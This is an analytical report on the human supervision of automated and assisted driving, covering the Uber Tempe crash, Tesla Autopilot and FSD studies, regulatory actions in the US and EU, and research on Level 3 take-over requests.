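According to the NTSB, the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact when it came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the collision. That was 15 metres more than an attentive driver needed to stop, and the car would cover those 15 metres in about 0.8 seconds. The driver therefore had to start reacting about 3.1 seconds before impact and press the brake at about 1.6 seconds. With the hardest braking possible for the car on that road (0.92 g, according to police tests), the driver could have started reacting as late as 2.8 seconds before impact.

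The NTSB found a clear line of sight to Herzberg from 5.6 seconds before impact and judged that the streetlights lit her path well enough. But drivers in a bend do not usually scan beyond their own lane, so a driver would more realistically have noticed her 3.9 seconds before impact. The dashboard video made the crash look harder to avoid, because she appears in it only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the video.

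The NTSB set a stricter deadline, calculating that the driver had to apply maximum braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend, or about two seconds before impact. It appears to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time remaining. But a car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have at its original speed in the same time, so the driver could have braked somewhat later and still stopped in time.

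A supervisor had less time to spare than a driver, because a supervisor also has to judge whether the car will brake by itself. A car braking comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 67 metres to stop, so it would have started braking about 0.4 seconds after leaving the bend. A supervisor who waited to feel the car slow down would then have had another 0.4 seconds to conclude that it was not going to brake. The NTSB reasonably found that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact, but the margin was small.

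Braking would have helped even if it came too late to stop the car. A driver who started reacting half a second after the 3.1-second deadline would have hit Herzberg at about 42 km/h instead of 63, and given her slightly more time to get out of the way. Vasquez looked up about two seconds after the deadline. She braked roughly 1.7 seconds after looking up, which is close to the reaction time assumed here, so slow reflexes were not the main problem.

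### The safeguards Uber had removed

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to take over while the other monitored the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the safety driver, arguing that a new tablet had made the notes simple enough for one person. The change also let Uber run more cars. The NTSB concluded that having only one person in the car removed the second observer and gave the driver more to do and an occasional reason to look away from the road.

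Uber's system also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving. The companies considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and its automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but the British organisation Thatcham Research got similar results on a closed track with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

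Uber had a camera pointed at Vasquez, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash. Managers checked drivers' videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 safety drivers breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber's policy was to dismiss drivers for this, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the other nine. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

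The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it blamed on an inadequate safety culture: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

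The Board also described Vasquez's long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", which makes it hard to separate her failure from Uber's. Watching the show was her choice, but Uber had already caught 18 colleagues using phones and had good reason to expect others to do the same.

### One prosecution and many changes

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. Maricopa County's prosecutors stepped aside because they had once worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, and neighbouring Yavapai County took over the review. In March 2019 its attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable.

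A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. That charge carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Maricopa County Superior Court, *Sentencing Order*, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

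Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing there a week later. Before resuming in Pittsburgh that December, Uber made the supervisor's job more manageable. Two people rode in each car again, shifts in the driver's seat lasted no more than four hours, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a manager if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also reduced the car's dependence on the supervisor. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's software no longer suppressed braking and kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

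Uber also cut its top testing speed from 72 to 40 km/h (45 to 25 mph). On the same assumptions about reaction and braking, this shortens the stopping distance from 59 metres to about 26. The lower speed probably did as much as any extra training to make supervision feasible, but Uber also learned less about driving on faster roads.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", an operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

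Vasquez had more control than this description suggests. Her brakes worked, she had completed three weeks of training that covered pedestrians stepping into the road, and she knew that Uber banned phones. The Arizona State Law Journal article asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly, but the timings suggest that a safety driver watching the road would have had more time. The decline in vigilance that Mackworth measured does not fully excuse her either. The show started at 9:16 pm, shortly before the car reached public roads, so her attention had not just lapsed after a long period of watching the road. She could have chosen not to start the show, although months of uneventful trips may have made her confident enough to do it.

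The term fits the distribution of punishment better. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. She was not innocent, but other people had contributed to the failure by deciding to remove her colleague, switch off Volvo's braking, suppress Uber's own braking and rarely check the videos. However, Uber paid a settlement, lost permission to test in Arizona and received severe public criticism from the NTSB.

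Suppose Vasquez had been entering a note on the tablet, as her job required, when the car came out of the bend. Looking down for little more than a second could have made her react too late. Prosecuting her then would have meant punishing her for a conflict between two duties Uber had given her. A rule that holds the safety driver responsible for every missed hazard would cover both this case and the actual crash, although she would deserve far less blame in this case.

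### Three crashes and a gap in control

In a 2020 paper on gaps in control, Calvert and colleagues applied tracking and tracing to the Tempe crash and two Tesla crashes. In Florida in 2016, a Tesla hit a lorry, and the Tesla's driver died. In California in 2018, another Tesla hit a parked police car. Calvert and colleagues argue that in all three cases the car failed tracking because it did not brake or swerve for an obstacle that people would want it to avoid.

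Nobody involved met the tracing condition either. The drivers could be expected to know that others might hold them responsible, but Calvert and colleagues doubted that they could monitor the automation well enough to fulfil that responsibility. The designers understood that their systems needed a human monitor, but the companies' disclaimers suggested that they did not fully accept responsibility for crashes. This case closely resembles that of the hypothetical car that scored 5 out of 5 in the Delft evaluation cascade, but here the same research group concluded that nobody had meaningful control.

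The evidence from Tempe supports the argument about designers better than the argument about drivers. Calvert and colleagues infer that the drivers lacked the capacity to monitor, partly because none of them made a suitable evasive manoeuvre. But a driver's failure to react while watching a television show is little evidence of what a driver who is trying to supervise can do. Calvert and colleagues also relied on the NTSB's preliminary report and were unsure how well the drivers had been trained. In its final report, the NTSB found that Vasquez knew how the system worked and ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor. The case for incapacity therefore rests mainly on the laboratory and simulator research that the paper cites.

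There is also a problem with the choice of cases. Calvert and colleagues use the three crashes as a "proxy" for partially automated vehicles in general, but all three became well known because supervision had failed. They can show that a gap in control is possible and how one arises, but not how often. The failure rate would be:

failure rate = interventions that supervisors missed / interventions that were needed

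The Tempe crash alone does not show how often safety drivers failed to intervene when needed. One miss in 10 needed interventions would be a failure rate of 10 per cent, while one in 10,000 would be 0.01 per cent. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers said that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The drivers may have prevented many collisions, but the NTSB report does not give the number of successful interventions.

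Crash records can also make supervision look better than it is, because most lapses cause no harm. Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds on the previous lap without consequence, and probably nobody would have known about it if she hadn't crashed later. Uber could have estimated how often its safety drivers looked away by reviewing a random sample of the videos it already had. Instead, it kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody can tell whether it caught 18 people out of 20 checked or out of 2,000.

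## Tesla owners as supervisors of driver assistance

A Tesla owner using driver assistance does much the same job as Vasquez did in Uber's test car, but without three weeks of training or an employer who can limit shifts. In 2015, Tesla released Autopilot, a Level 2 system that mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. In 2020, it began giving selected owners Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, another Level 2 system, which also handles turns and junctions on city streets.

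Tesla deployed these systems by selling them to the public, but FSD Beta also resembled a very large pilot. Tesla chose early users partly by their safety scores, collected data from their cars and warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Owners received written instructions, but no instructor taught them to supervise the car or tested whether they could.

### Interviews with 103 users

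Researchers at Delft interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta. They recruited mainly in the United States and Canada, the only countries where FSD Beta was available, by contacting Tesla groups on social media and asking participants to refer others. The interviews took place on Zoom, lasted 78 minutes on average, and combined set questions with follow-ups. In 2025, Suryana and colleagues excluded four interviews in German and analysed the other 99 transcripts for tracking and tracing.

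To study tracking, the team searched the transcripts for passages about four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring. They classified each passage by whether the feature had behaved as Tesla describes and whether the driver felt safe or trusted the feature.

Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring passed both tests in more than 80 per cent of passages. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. Some drivers credited these features with preventing collisions they had not seen coming, while others said their cars braked for no reason. One driver had to take over to keep the car from running over a piece of wood at highway speed.

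In an earlier paper on the same interviews, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) compared the car's behaviour with what the driver wanted. They counted comments about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. Their counts add up as follows.

| Driver's perception | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
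| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the system | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never felt unsafe when the car did what they wanted, but in 13 comments they felt safe even though it did not. One driver felt safe despite sudden braking because they had a foot on the accelerator, ready to override it. Another noticed that the car signalled differently from human drivers and took this as a sign that it drove better. The first driver was supervising the car and the second was deferring to it, but both would score the same on a survey of how safe people feel.

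The 2025 analysis assessed tracing only for the driver, because Tesla's instructions make the driver responsible. Thirty-nine participants described keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 described using one. Twenty-six said that how alert they stayed depended on the system, and 28 said the same about their readiness to correct the car. Participants were generally more careful with FSD Beta than with Autopilot, particularly on highways, where Autopilot seemed reliable. One had stopped paying full attention on familiar roads. Another said that driving without lane keeping felt like learning to drive again, which sounds like the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted.

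Other participants thought that automation made them more attentive. They said they looked further ahead and checked their mirrors more often because they no longer had to make constant small steering corrections. This is plausible, but interviews cannot establish whether they would notice a hazard sooner.

The study shows less about how well drivers understood the system, because its "knowledge" criterion covers only Tesla's rules about hands and alertness. One participant, who had no vision on the right side, valued the blind-spot display. It may well have made that driver safer, but the driver would have struggled to notice when it was wrong.

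Nineteen participants agreed that they had to stay in control of the car and responsible for it, and one expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. The analysis reports no group that disagreed, but it kept only themes that at least five drivers had mentioned, so it would have left out a view held by four or fewer. The counts do not show what share of owners behave in a particular way, both because of this threshold and because many participants did not mention every topic.

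Suryana and colleagues conclude that the two Tesla systems do not fully satisfy meaningful human control. They had no vehicle data to check the drivers' accounts, and no second researcher coded the passages independently. Their participants were enthusiasts, many of whom Tesla had screened for safe driving, so they may have known more and driven more carefully than ordinary owners. If so, there is reason to expect that ordinary owners lapse at least as often as these drivers admitted to.

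### Responsibility and the sense of hazard

Suryana took the argument further in the doctoral thesis defended in June 2026. One of its propositions is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Delft candidates submit such propositions for debate, so this is a position and not an experimental result.

The interviews support a slightly different claim, that drivers pay more attention when they expect the car to make a mistake. Their sense of responsibility may not change in the same way. A driver who relaxes on an empty highway can still believe that any crash would be their fault. The interviewees generally accepted responsibility, even though many admitted to relaxing with Autopilot. The simulator experiment by George and colleagues cannot show whether attention and responsibility differ in this way, because its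 participants faced a possible collision on every automated drive. A better study would record where the same drivers looked on quiet and difficult roads, and how responsible they said they felt on each.

If the proposition holds only for attention, it is still a serious problem for driver assistance, because a car that drives well removes the sense of danger that keeps its supervisor alert. Warnings may not restore that alertness, since drivers soon learn to ignore them when there is no hazard. The 2025 interview analysis suggests a more practical response, which is to remind drivers more strictly on highways, where they tend to relax, and less often in cities, where traffic already holds their attention.

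### How a car monitors its driver

Driver monitoring systems cannot measure attention directly, so they rely on signs of it. In the older method, a sensor in the steering system measures torque, the turning force of the driver's hands on the wheel. If the sensor detects too little force for a set time, the car shows a reminder. If the driver still does not respond, the car adds sounds and eventually turns off the assistance. Newer systems also use a camera that faces the driver, often with infrared light so it works at night. Software locates the face and estimates where the head and eyes are pointing.

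| | Steering torque | Driver-facing camera |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Turning force on the wheel | Head position, eye direction and eyelids |
| What it can detect | A wheel that nobody is turning or pulling on | Long glances away, closed eyes and, in some systems, a phone in the hand |
| What it can miss | A driver who holds the wheel but looks elsewhere | A driver who looks at the road but is thinking about something else |
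| Common false alarm | Hands resting too lightly on the wheel | Eyes hidden by sunglasses or poor light |

One of the Delft interviewees found that Autopilot did not detect a hand resting on top of the wheel. False alarms like this teach drivers to satisfy the sensor, which does not require watching the road. Some drivers also deliberately evade monitoring. Suryana and colleagues recommend several layers of checks because a torque sensor alone is easy to defeat.

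A camera comes closer to measuring what the supervisor's job requires, but the designer still has to decide how long a driver may look away before the car reacts. If the system waits five seconds, a car at 110 km/h travels 153 metres before the warning. A shorter limit catches more dangerous glances but also triggers warnings for drivers who are checking a mirror or reading a road sign. In Uber's test car, a warning after a few seconds would probably have interrupted Vasquez's viewing many times before the crash.

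### What drivers do over several weeks

Studies of drivers on real roads have had mixed results. The most favourable result comes from Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who fitted Tesla owners' cars with cameras and published their analysis in 2019. The owners had driven about 181,000 km with Autopilot on. The researchers examined thousands of disengagements and found that drivers took over in difficult situations without obvious delay. They concluded that these drivers had stayed vigilant enough to supervise Autopilot.

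But that study examined moments when drivers intervened, so it could easily overlook moments when they should have intervened and did not. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of these missed interventions, which the Tempe records could not supply either. In a 2021 paper, Alberto Morando and colleagues, also at MIT, compared where drivers looked before and after 290 switches from Autopilot to manual driving. They found that drivers looked away from the road more, and for longer at a time, while Autopilot was on. These drivers did regain control, but they were less prepared for a sudden hazard in the seconds before they did.

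Drivers' attention also changes with experience. In a four-week trial that Ian Reagan and colleagues published in 2021, ten volunteers in Massachusetts borrowed a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which controls both steering and speed, and ten borrowed a Range Rover whose system controlled only speed. At first the Volvo drivers behaved much as they did when driving by hand. After a month they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The groups were small, but the study followed the same people over time, so differences between careful and careless drivers alone cannot explain the change.

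The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, published two further month-long studies in 2024. In one, 29 volunteers did other things at the wheel more often when using Pilot Assist than when driving unassisted. In the other, 14 first-time Autopilot users drove a Tesla Model 3. They covered a little over 19,000 km with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every 5 km. In about half of these warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but had not applied enough force.

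The Tesla drivers learned to respond to reminders before they escalated. Over the weeks, however, they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the reminders, and returned to other activities sooner after a reminder ended. A company that counted only escalated warnings could therefore conclude that its customers were becoming better supervisors when they were becoming less attentive. Drivers usually responded to the reminders quickly, so the reminders appear to interrupt inattention without doing much to prevent it from returning.

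Fourteen novices driving borrowed cars cannot represent millions of owners, and none of these studies was large enough to measure how often inattention leads to a crash. But the studies' results do not depend on drivers' memories or honesty, and they agree with the interviewees' reports that they relaxed as their trust grew.

### The 2023 recall and later US inquiries

In August 2021 the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Autopilot after a series of Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes, much like the 2018 collision with a parked police car described in the Delft analysis. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found 467 relevant to the inquiry. In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla had hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

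For 109 crashes, the investigators had enough data to estimate how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, it had been visible for at least five seconds. On the assumptions used for Tempe (1.5 seconds to react, then braking at 7 metres per second squared), a driver at 110 km/h must start reacting 3.7 seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle to stop in time. Five seconds would therefore usually have been enough for a driver watching the road.

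Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled about two million cars in December 2023. Its software update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024. It concluded that Autopilot's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for the wide range of conditions in which they could use it. On the same day it opened an inquiry into the recall, partly because crashes had continued in updated cars. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

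This differed from the response to the Tempe crash, after which only the driver was prosecuted. NHTSA treated inattention as a foreseeable effect of the product and made the manufacturer responsible for reducing it. Drivers still had a legal duty to supervise, but Tesla could no longer rely on that duty alone.

NHTSA's later inquiries concern FSD, which drives in more places, so drivers have more kinds of mistake to catch. In October 2024 the regulator began examining four crashes in poor visibility, including one in which a Model Y killed a pedestrian. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, on the site CarComplaints, reports that NHTSA upgraded the inquiry in March 2026 to cover more than 3.2 million cars. Investigators found evidence that the software can fail to detect that glare or fog is affecting its cameras, or can warn the driver too late. A driver who can see the road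 clearly may therefore not know that the car's view is impaired.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into traffic violations such as driving through red lights and entering the wrong lane. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in a report carried by Sina, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the inquiry initially covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. Tesla had not yet commented, but it updated the software that week.

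An attentive driver can easily see a red light, but supervising a car's response to it is hard. A car at 60 km/h that brakes comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, has to start braking 46 metres before the stop line. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs 45 metres. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake therefore has about a tenth of a second to decide that it won't. A driver with a foot over the brake may react in one second, which leaves another half-second to decide, and a car that slightly overshoots the line may still stop short of crossing traffic. Even so, the safest drivers would often have to brake before they knew that the car had made a mistake.

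### European approval

Before the system went on sale, European regulators had to decide how much supervision to require. UN Regulation 171 makes manufacturers responsible for helping drivers supervise, since it requires them to discourage over-reliance with a mix of visual, audible and tactile warnings (Electrek, 2026). Manufacturers must also report safety-critical incidents and send the approval authority performance reports at least once a year.

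Tesla's system did not completely fit existing rules. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, notes that comparable systems require hands on the wheel, although authorities can already approve hands-off driving on motorways. Tesla's system does not need continuous physical input from the driver, and it can adapt its speed to other traffic in a way that departs from current legislation. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system seemed to go beyond even the forthcoming amendments to Regulation 171.

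The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's driver assistance system on 10 April 2026, at first only for the Netherlands. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver keeps ignoring the warnings, the system becomes temporarily unavailable. RDW stresses that the European and American versions are not comparable, so safety results from the United States, good or bad, are weak evidence about the European version.

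RDW tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads and used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe, according to its June 2026 *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. By then, nearly 40,000 equipped cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW also told Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

RDW did not define a relevant incident or say whether the system was on for all 24 million km. The distance is also too short to establish much about deaths. At an illustrative rate of five deaths per billion kilometres, the expected number is 0.12, so there would probably be none even if the system doubled the risk. Figures on how often drivers ignored warnings or lost access to the system would be better evidence about supervision, but RDW's explanation does not include any.

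Speed became the main obstacle to wider approval. The original version let drivers choose a margin of up to 50 per cent above the limit. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany agreed with Tesla on a maximum of 10 per cent and then backed approval across the European Union. RDW approved the lower maximum on 3 November. *De +50 % à +10 %* (Tesla Mag, 2026) reports that the margin now returns to zero whenever the car starts. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving because regulators thought the old name misleading.

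The lower margin also makes the supervisor's job easier. In a 30 km/h zone, the maximum speed falls from 45 to 33 km/h, which shortens the stopping distance from about 30 metres to 20 on the assumptions used above. In the Delft framework's terms, the old setting let the car track a driver's wish to hurry at the expense of society's reasons for the limit. The new setting still does this, but much less. RDW approved further changes, to the system's driver warnings, on 16 November, according to Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită* (2026).

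About a dozen EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval by late November, according to dpa-AFX's *EU Delays Vote On Tesla's Assisted Driving System To December 15* (2026). Approval for the whole EU needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. The responsible committee has discussed the system twice without voting. Bhattacharjee's *Tesla Faces Crucial Dec. 15 EU Vote on Self-Driving Tech* reports that the draft agenda for the committee's meeting on 15 December 2026 mentions a possible vote, and that France and Sweden have raised objections. A rejection could also invalidate the national approvals, according to Reuters reporting in *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026).

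### Tesla's comparison with average drivers

Tesla argues that supervised FSD is already much safer than ordinary driving. In a presentation sent to Swedish regulators in April 2026, it said that cars using the system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. It also suggested that the technology could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* describes these claims and why independent researchers dispute them.

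One problem is that Tesla counted crashes in which its cars' airbags had deployed, but compared them with a US crash rate that included much milder collisions. Suppose, for illustration, that the average car has a crash of any kind every 500,000 km and one crash in four sets off an airbag, so it has an airbag crash every 2 million km. A Tesla with an airbag crash every 3.5 million km would look seven times safer compared with the first figure, but only 1.75 times safer compared with the second.

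The average US vehicle is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks some of its safety equipment. Part of any difference may therefore come from features such as emergency braking that work whether or not FSD is on. The estimate of lives saved is also based on the assumption that FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles.

Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions. Its published method counts crashes in which the system was active within the previous five seconds, which addresses the common criticism that drivers or the software might switch it off just before impact. RDW said it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics. RDW compared test vehicles using the system in Europe with recent Teslas that lacked it, which removes much of the problem with vehicle age. However, drivers of test vehicles may supervise the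 system more carefully than customers do.

Even a perfectly matched crash rate would measure the car and driver together. Two versions of the system could crash equally often, one because the automation rarely needs help and the other because attentive drivers keep correcting it. The second version would become much more dangerous if its drivers relaxed, as the volunteers in the month-long studies did. To tell the two apart, Tesla or a regulator would have to count how often each version needed help.

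## Drivers asked to take back control from Level 3 systems

Level 3 systems relieve the driver of continuous supervision, which Tesla owners did less well as their trust grew. The difficulty comes when the system issues a take-over request, because a driver who is watching a film may have only a few seconds to turn their attention back to the motorway.

### From the request to control

Suppose a driver is typing a message on a phone when a tone sounds because the car is nearing the end of the stretch it can handle. The driver has to notice the tone, look up and find out what it means, usually from a message on the dashboard. The driver also has to put down the phone, return both hands to the wheel and find the pedals. The driver then needs to work out how fast the car is going, what is ahead and whether anything is coming up behind before choosing sensibly between braking, changing lanes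 and carrying on. These steps overlap, and Pipkorn (2022) found that their order and timing vary from driver to driver in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology.

Most research summarizes the handover as a single number, the take-over time, which runs until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to switch the automation off. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found a mean of 2.7 seconds. Only three of those studies took place on real roads, and most of the others used simulators. In most simulator studies the first push on the brake or turn of the wheel counts as taking over, so a driver can record a fast time without having understood the scene. In a review the same year, Anthony McDonald and colleagues estimated that each extra second of warning adds about 0.27 seconds to the take-over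 time. The average therefore partly reflects how urgent the researchers made the task.

In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) timed each step of taking back control on a test track near Gothenburg. Drivers received a take-over request either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle.

| Step (mean seconds after the request) | 9-second warning | 18-second warning |
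|---|---|---|
| First look at the dashboard display | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| At least part of a hand on the wheel | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| First look at the road ahead | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Automation switched off | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Eyes settle on the road until the obstacle | 5.7 | 9.3 |

On average, drivers put a hand on the wheel before they first looked at the road. If a hand on the wheel had been the test of readiness, drivers with the shorter warning would have passed it about three seconds before their eyes settled on the road. At 70 km/h, the speed on the straights, a car travels 58 metres in that time. Drivers with the longer warning were not necessarily slower to recover, despite the 9.3 seconds in their column, because they had more time to look ahead, glance away and look back.

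### Who sat in the driver's seat in L3Pilot

L3Pilot, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was Europe's first comprehensive public-road trial of Level 3 systems. Volkswagen coordinated the 34 organisations involved, and the project cost €68 million, of which the European Commission paid €36 million. According to Chalmers (2021), the partners drove 70 equipped vehicles in seven countries between April 2019 and February 2021. The cars covered about 200,000 km of motorway in automated mode, the same distance in manual mode for comparison, and more than 24,000 km of city streets in automated mode. The total automated distance, more than 220,000 km, is far too short to measure the rate of rare crashes.

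The partners tested one system for traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, another for motorways at up to 130 km/h, and others for city driving and parking. *Open Data Supplementing Information* (Weber, Hiller and colleagues, 2022) lists who took part.

| System | Professional and safety drivers | Ordinary drivers | Users in a passenger seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway and traffic jam | 143 | 338 | 0 |
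| City | 17 | 0 | 160 |
| Parking | 4 | 85 | 3 |

In the city trials, only 17 professionals could take over from the system, and they presumably expected to have to intervene in a prototype and knew how. The 160 passengers could report how the ride felt, but the trials could not show whether they would have taken over in time.

Most motorway participants were ordinary drivers, but not all of their results come from automated cars on roads. Slides that Merat, Lee and colleagues (2021) presented at the project's final event list 58 professionals and 296 non-professionals in the motorway part of the user evaluation. Of the non-professionals, 60 drove a simulator and the other 236 took part at the pilot sites or in cars that a human secretly drove. According to RWTH Aachen's *Pressemitteilungen 2021* (2021), the extra studies, which involved some 600 people, were done because safety requirements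 and legal issues made some uses of the systems hard to investigate in the large road trial.

*Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, a simulator study, reports that as drivers gained experience with the system, they trusted it more and spent more of their time on other activities, especially ones that occupied both hands. A driver holding a laptop has more to put away before taking over than one glancing at a screen, so first-day results probably overstate how well experienced users take back control.

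The project's public summary, *Periodic Reporting for period 3* on the European Commission's research portal CORDIS, is favourable about comfort and describes participants' experiences as clearly positive. But it calls the results "still somewhat inconclusive" because the systems were not mature and worked only in limited conditions. The project's successor, Hi-Drive, aimed to widen those conditions.

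Outsiders cannot use the open driving data to compare how professionals and ordinary drivers took over, because the data cover free driving, following another vehicle, traffic jams and lane changes, but not take-overs. The carmakers also insisted that nobody be able to compare their systems, so the project merged the results and hid which site had supplied them. As a result, an outside analyst could not identify any prototype whose drivers regularly took back control late.

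### Thirty drivers on a Gothenburg road

One L3Pilot study, *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022), did examine take-overs in real traffic. The participants were 30 Volvo employees, none of whom worked as test drivers or on developing automated driving. The car, a Volvo XC90, only appeared to be automated. A person in the middle of the back seat drove it with a second steering wheel and set of pedals that the participants could not see, a setup known as a Wizard-of-Oz study. The participants believed this person was there to supervise the automation.

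Each participant drove two laps of about 30 km at 70 or 80 km/h, with four periods of automated driving, each lasting four to six minutes. They could bring a phone, a magazine or whatever else they liked. Every period ended with a tone, the message "Autopilot ending" and a bar on the dashboard that shrank over six seconds. To take over, the driver held down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. The researchers then coded from video where the driver was looking, ten times a second, from 30 seconds before each request until 30 seconds after it.

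Participants looked at the road ahead about 75 per cent of the time when driving by hand, but 41 per cent of the time in the last half-minute of automation. One participant looked away for about five minutes, almost a whole spell of automation. At the moment of the request to take back control, 37 per cent of drivers' gaze was on the road. One second later it was 8 per cent, because the message had drawn their eyes down to the dashboard. Attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to the level of manual driving.

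*Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (2023), a companion paper on the same drives, reports that every participant switched the automation off within 10 seconds. In 72 per cent of take-overs, the driver first looked at the dashboard. Drivers' responses depended more on where they were looking when the request came than on how many requests they had already received. Pipkorn adds in the thesis that in about 5 per cent of cases, drivers switched the automation off without looking at the road ahead.

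The 15-second figure is approximate because the researchers chose the boundary by inspecting a graph. They report no significant difference from manual driving after 15 seconds (p = 0.79), but the test statistic printed beside it (z = −2.67) would give a p-value of about 0.008. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, since the two medians are almost identical, at 71.3 and 71.4 per cent.

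The 15 seconds is harder to interpret as a measure of safety. No hazard followed the requests, and a driver on a clear road may have no urgent reason to look ahead. The figure shows when normal habits returned, which may be later than when the driver could have handled an emergency. The design of the request also matters, since a message projected onto the windscreen might have kept more drivers looking up. However, these drivers had practised the procedure several times and had been away from driving for only a few minutes, so a tired owner who had been watching films for an hour could easily do worse.

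### With an obstacle in the road

The test-track experiments added a hazard. In the one that timed each step, 48 Volvo employees followed another car for half an hour. The lead car then changed lanes, revealing a stationary inflatable car three seconds ahead. Thirty-three participants had been using simulated automation and were asked to take back control either 6 or 15 seconds before the inflatable car came into view. The other 15 had been driving with adaptive cruise control, which manages only the car's speed.

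Nobody hit the dummy. The drivers with the shorter warning swerved about 1.6 times as hard as those with the longer one, and slightly harder than the cruise-control group. Pipkorn and colleagues also describe three drivers who were unusually slow to switch the automation off. Two had fumbled the buttons, and the third had both feet up on the seat and a phone and a notebook to put away. All three happened to have the longer warning. With the shorter one, they might not have switched the automation off before the dummy appeared.

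In a related experiment, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (*Automation Aftereffects*) had 17 participants take over shortly before a simulated road-work zone. All of them got through without touching a cone, but this was an easier test because they had already driven through the same zone by hand.

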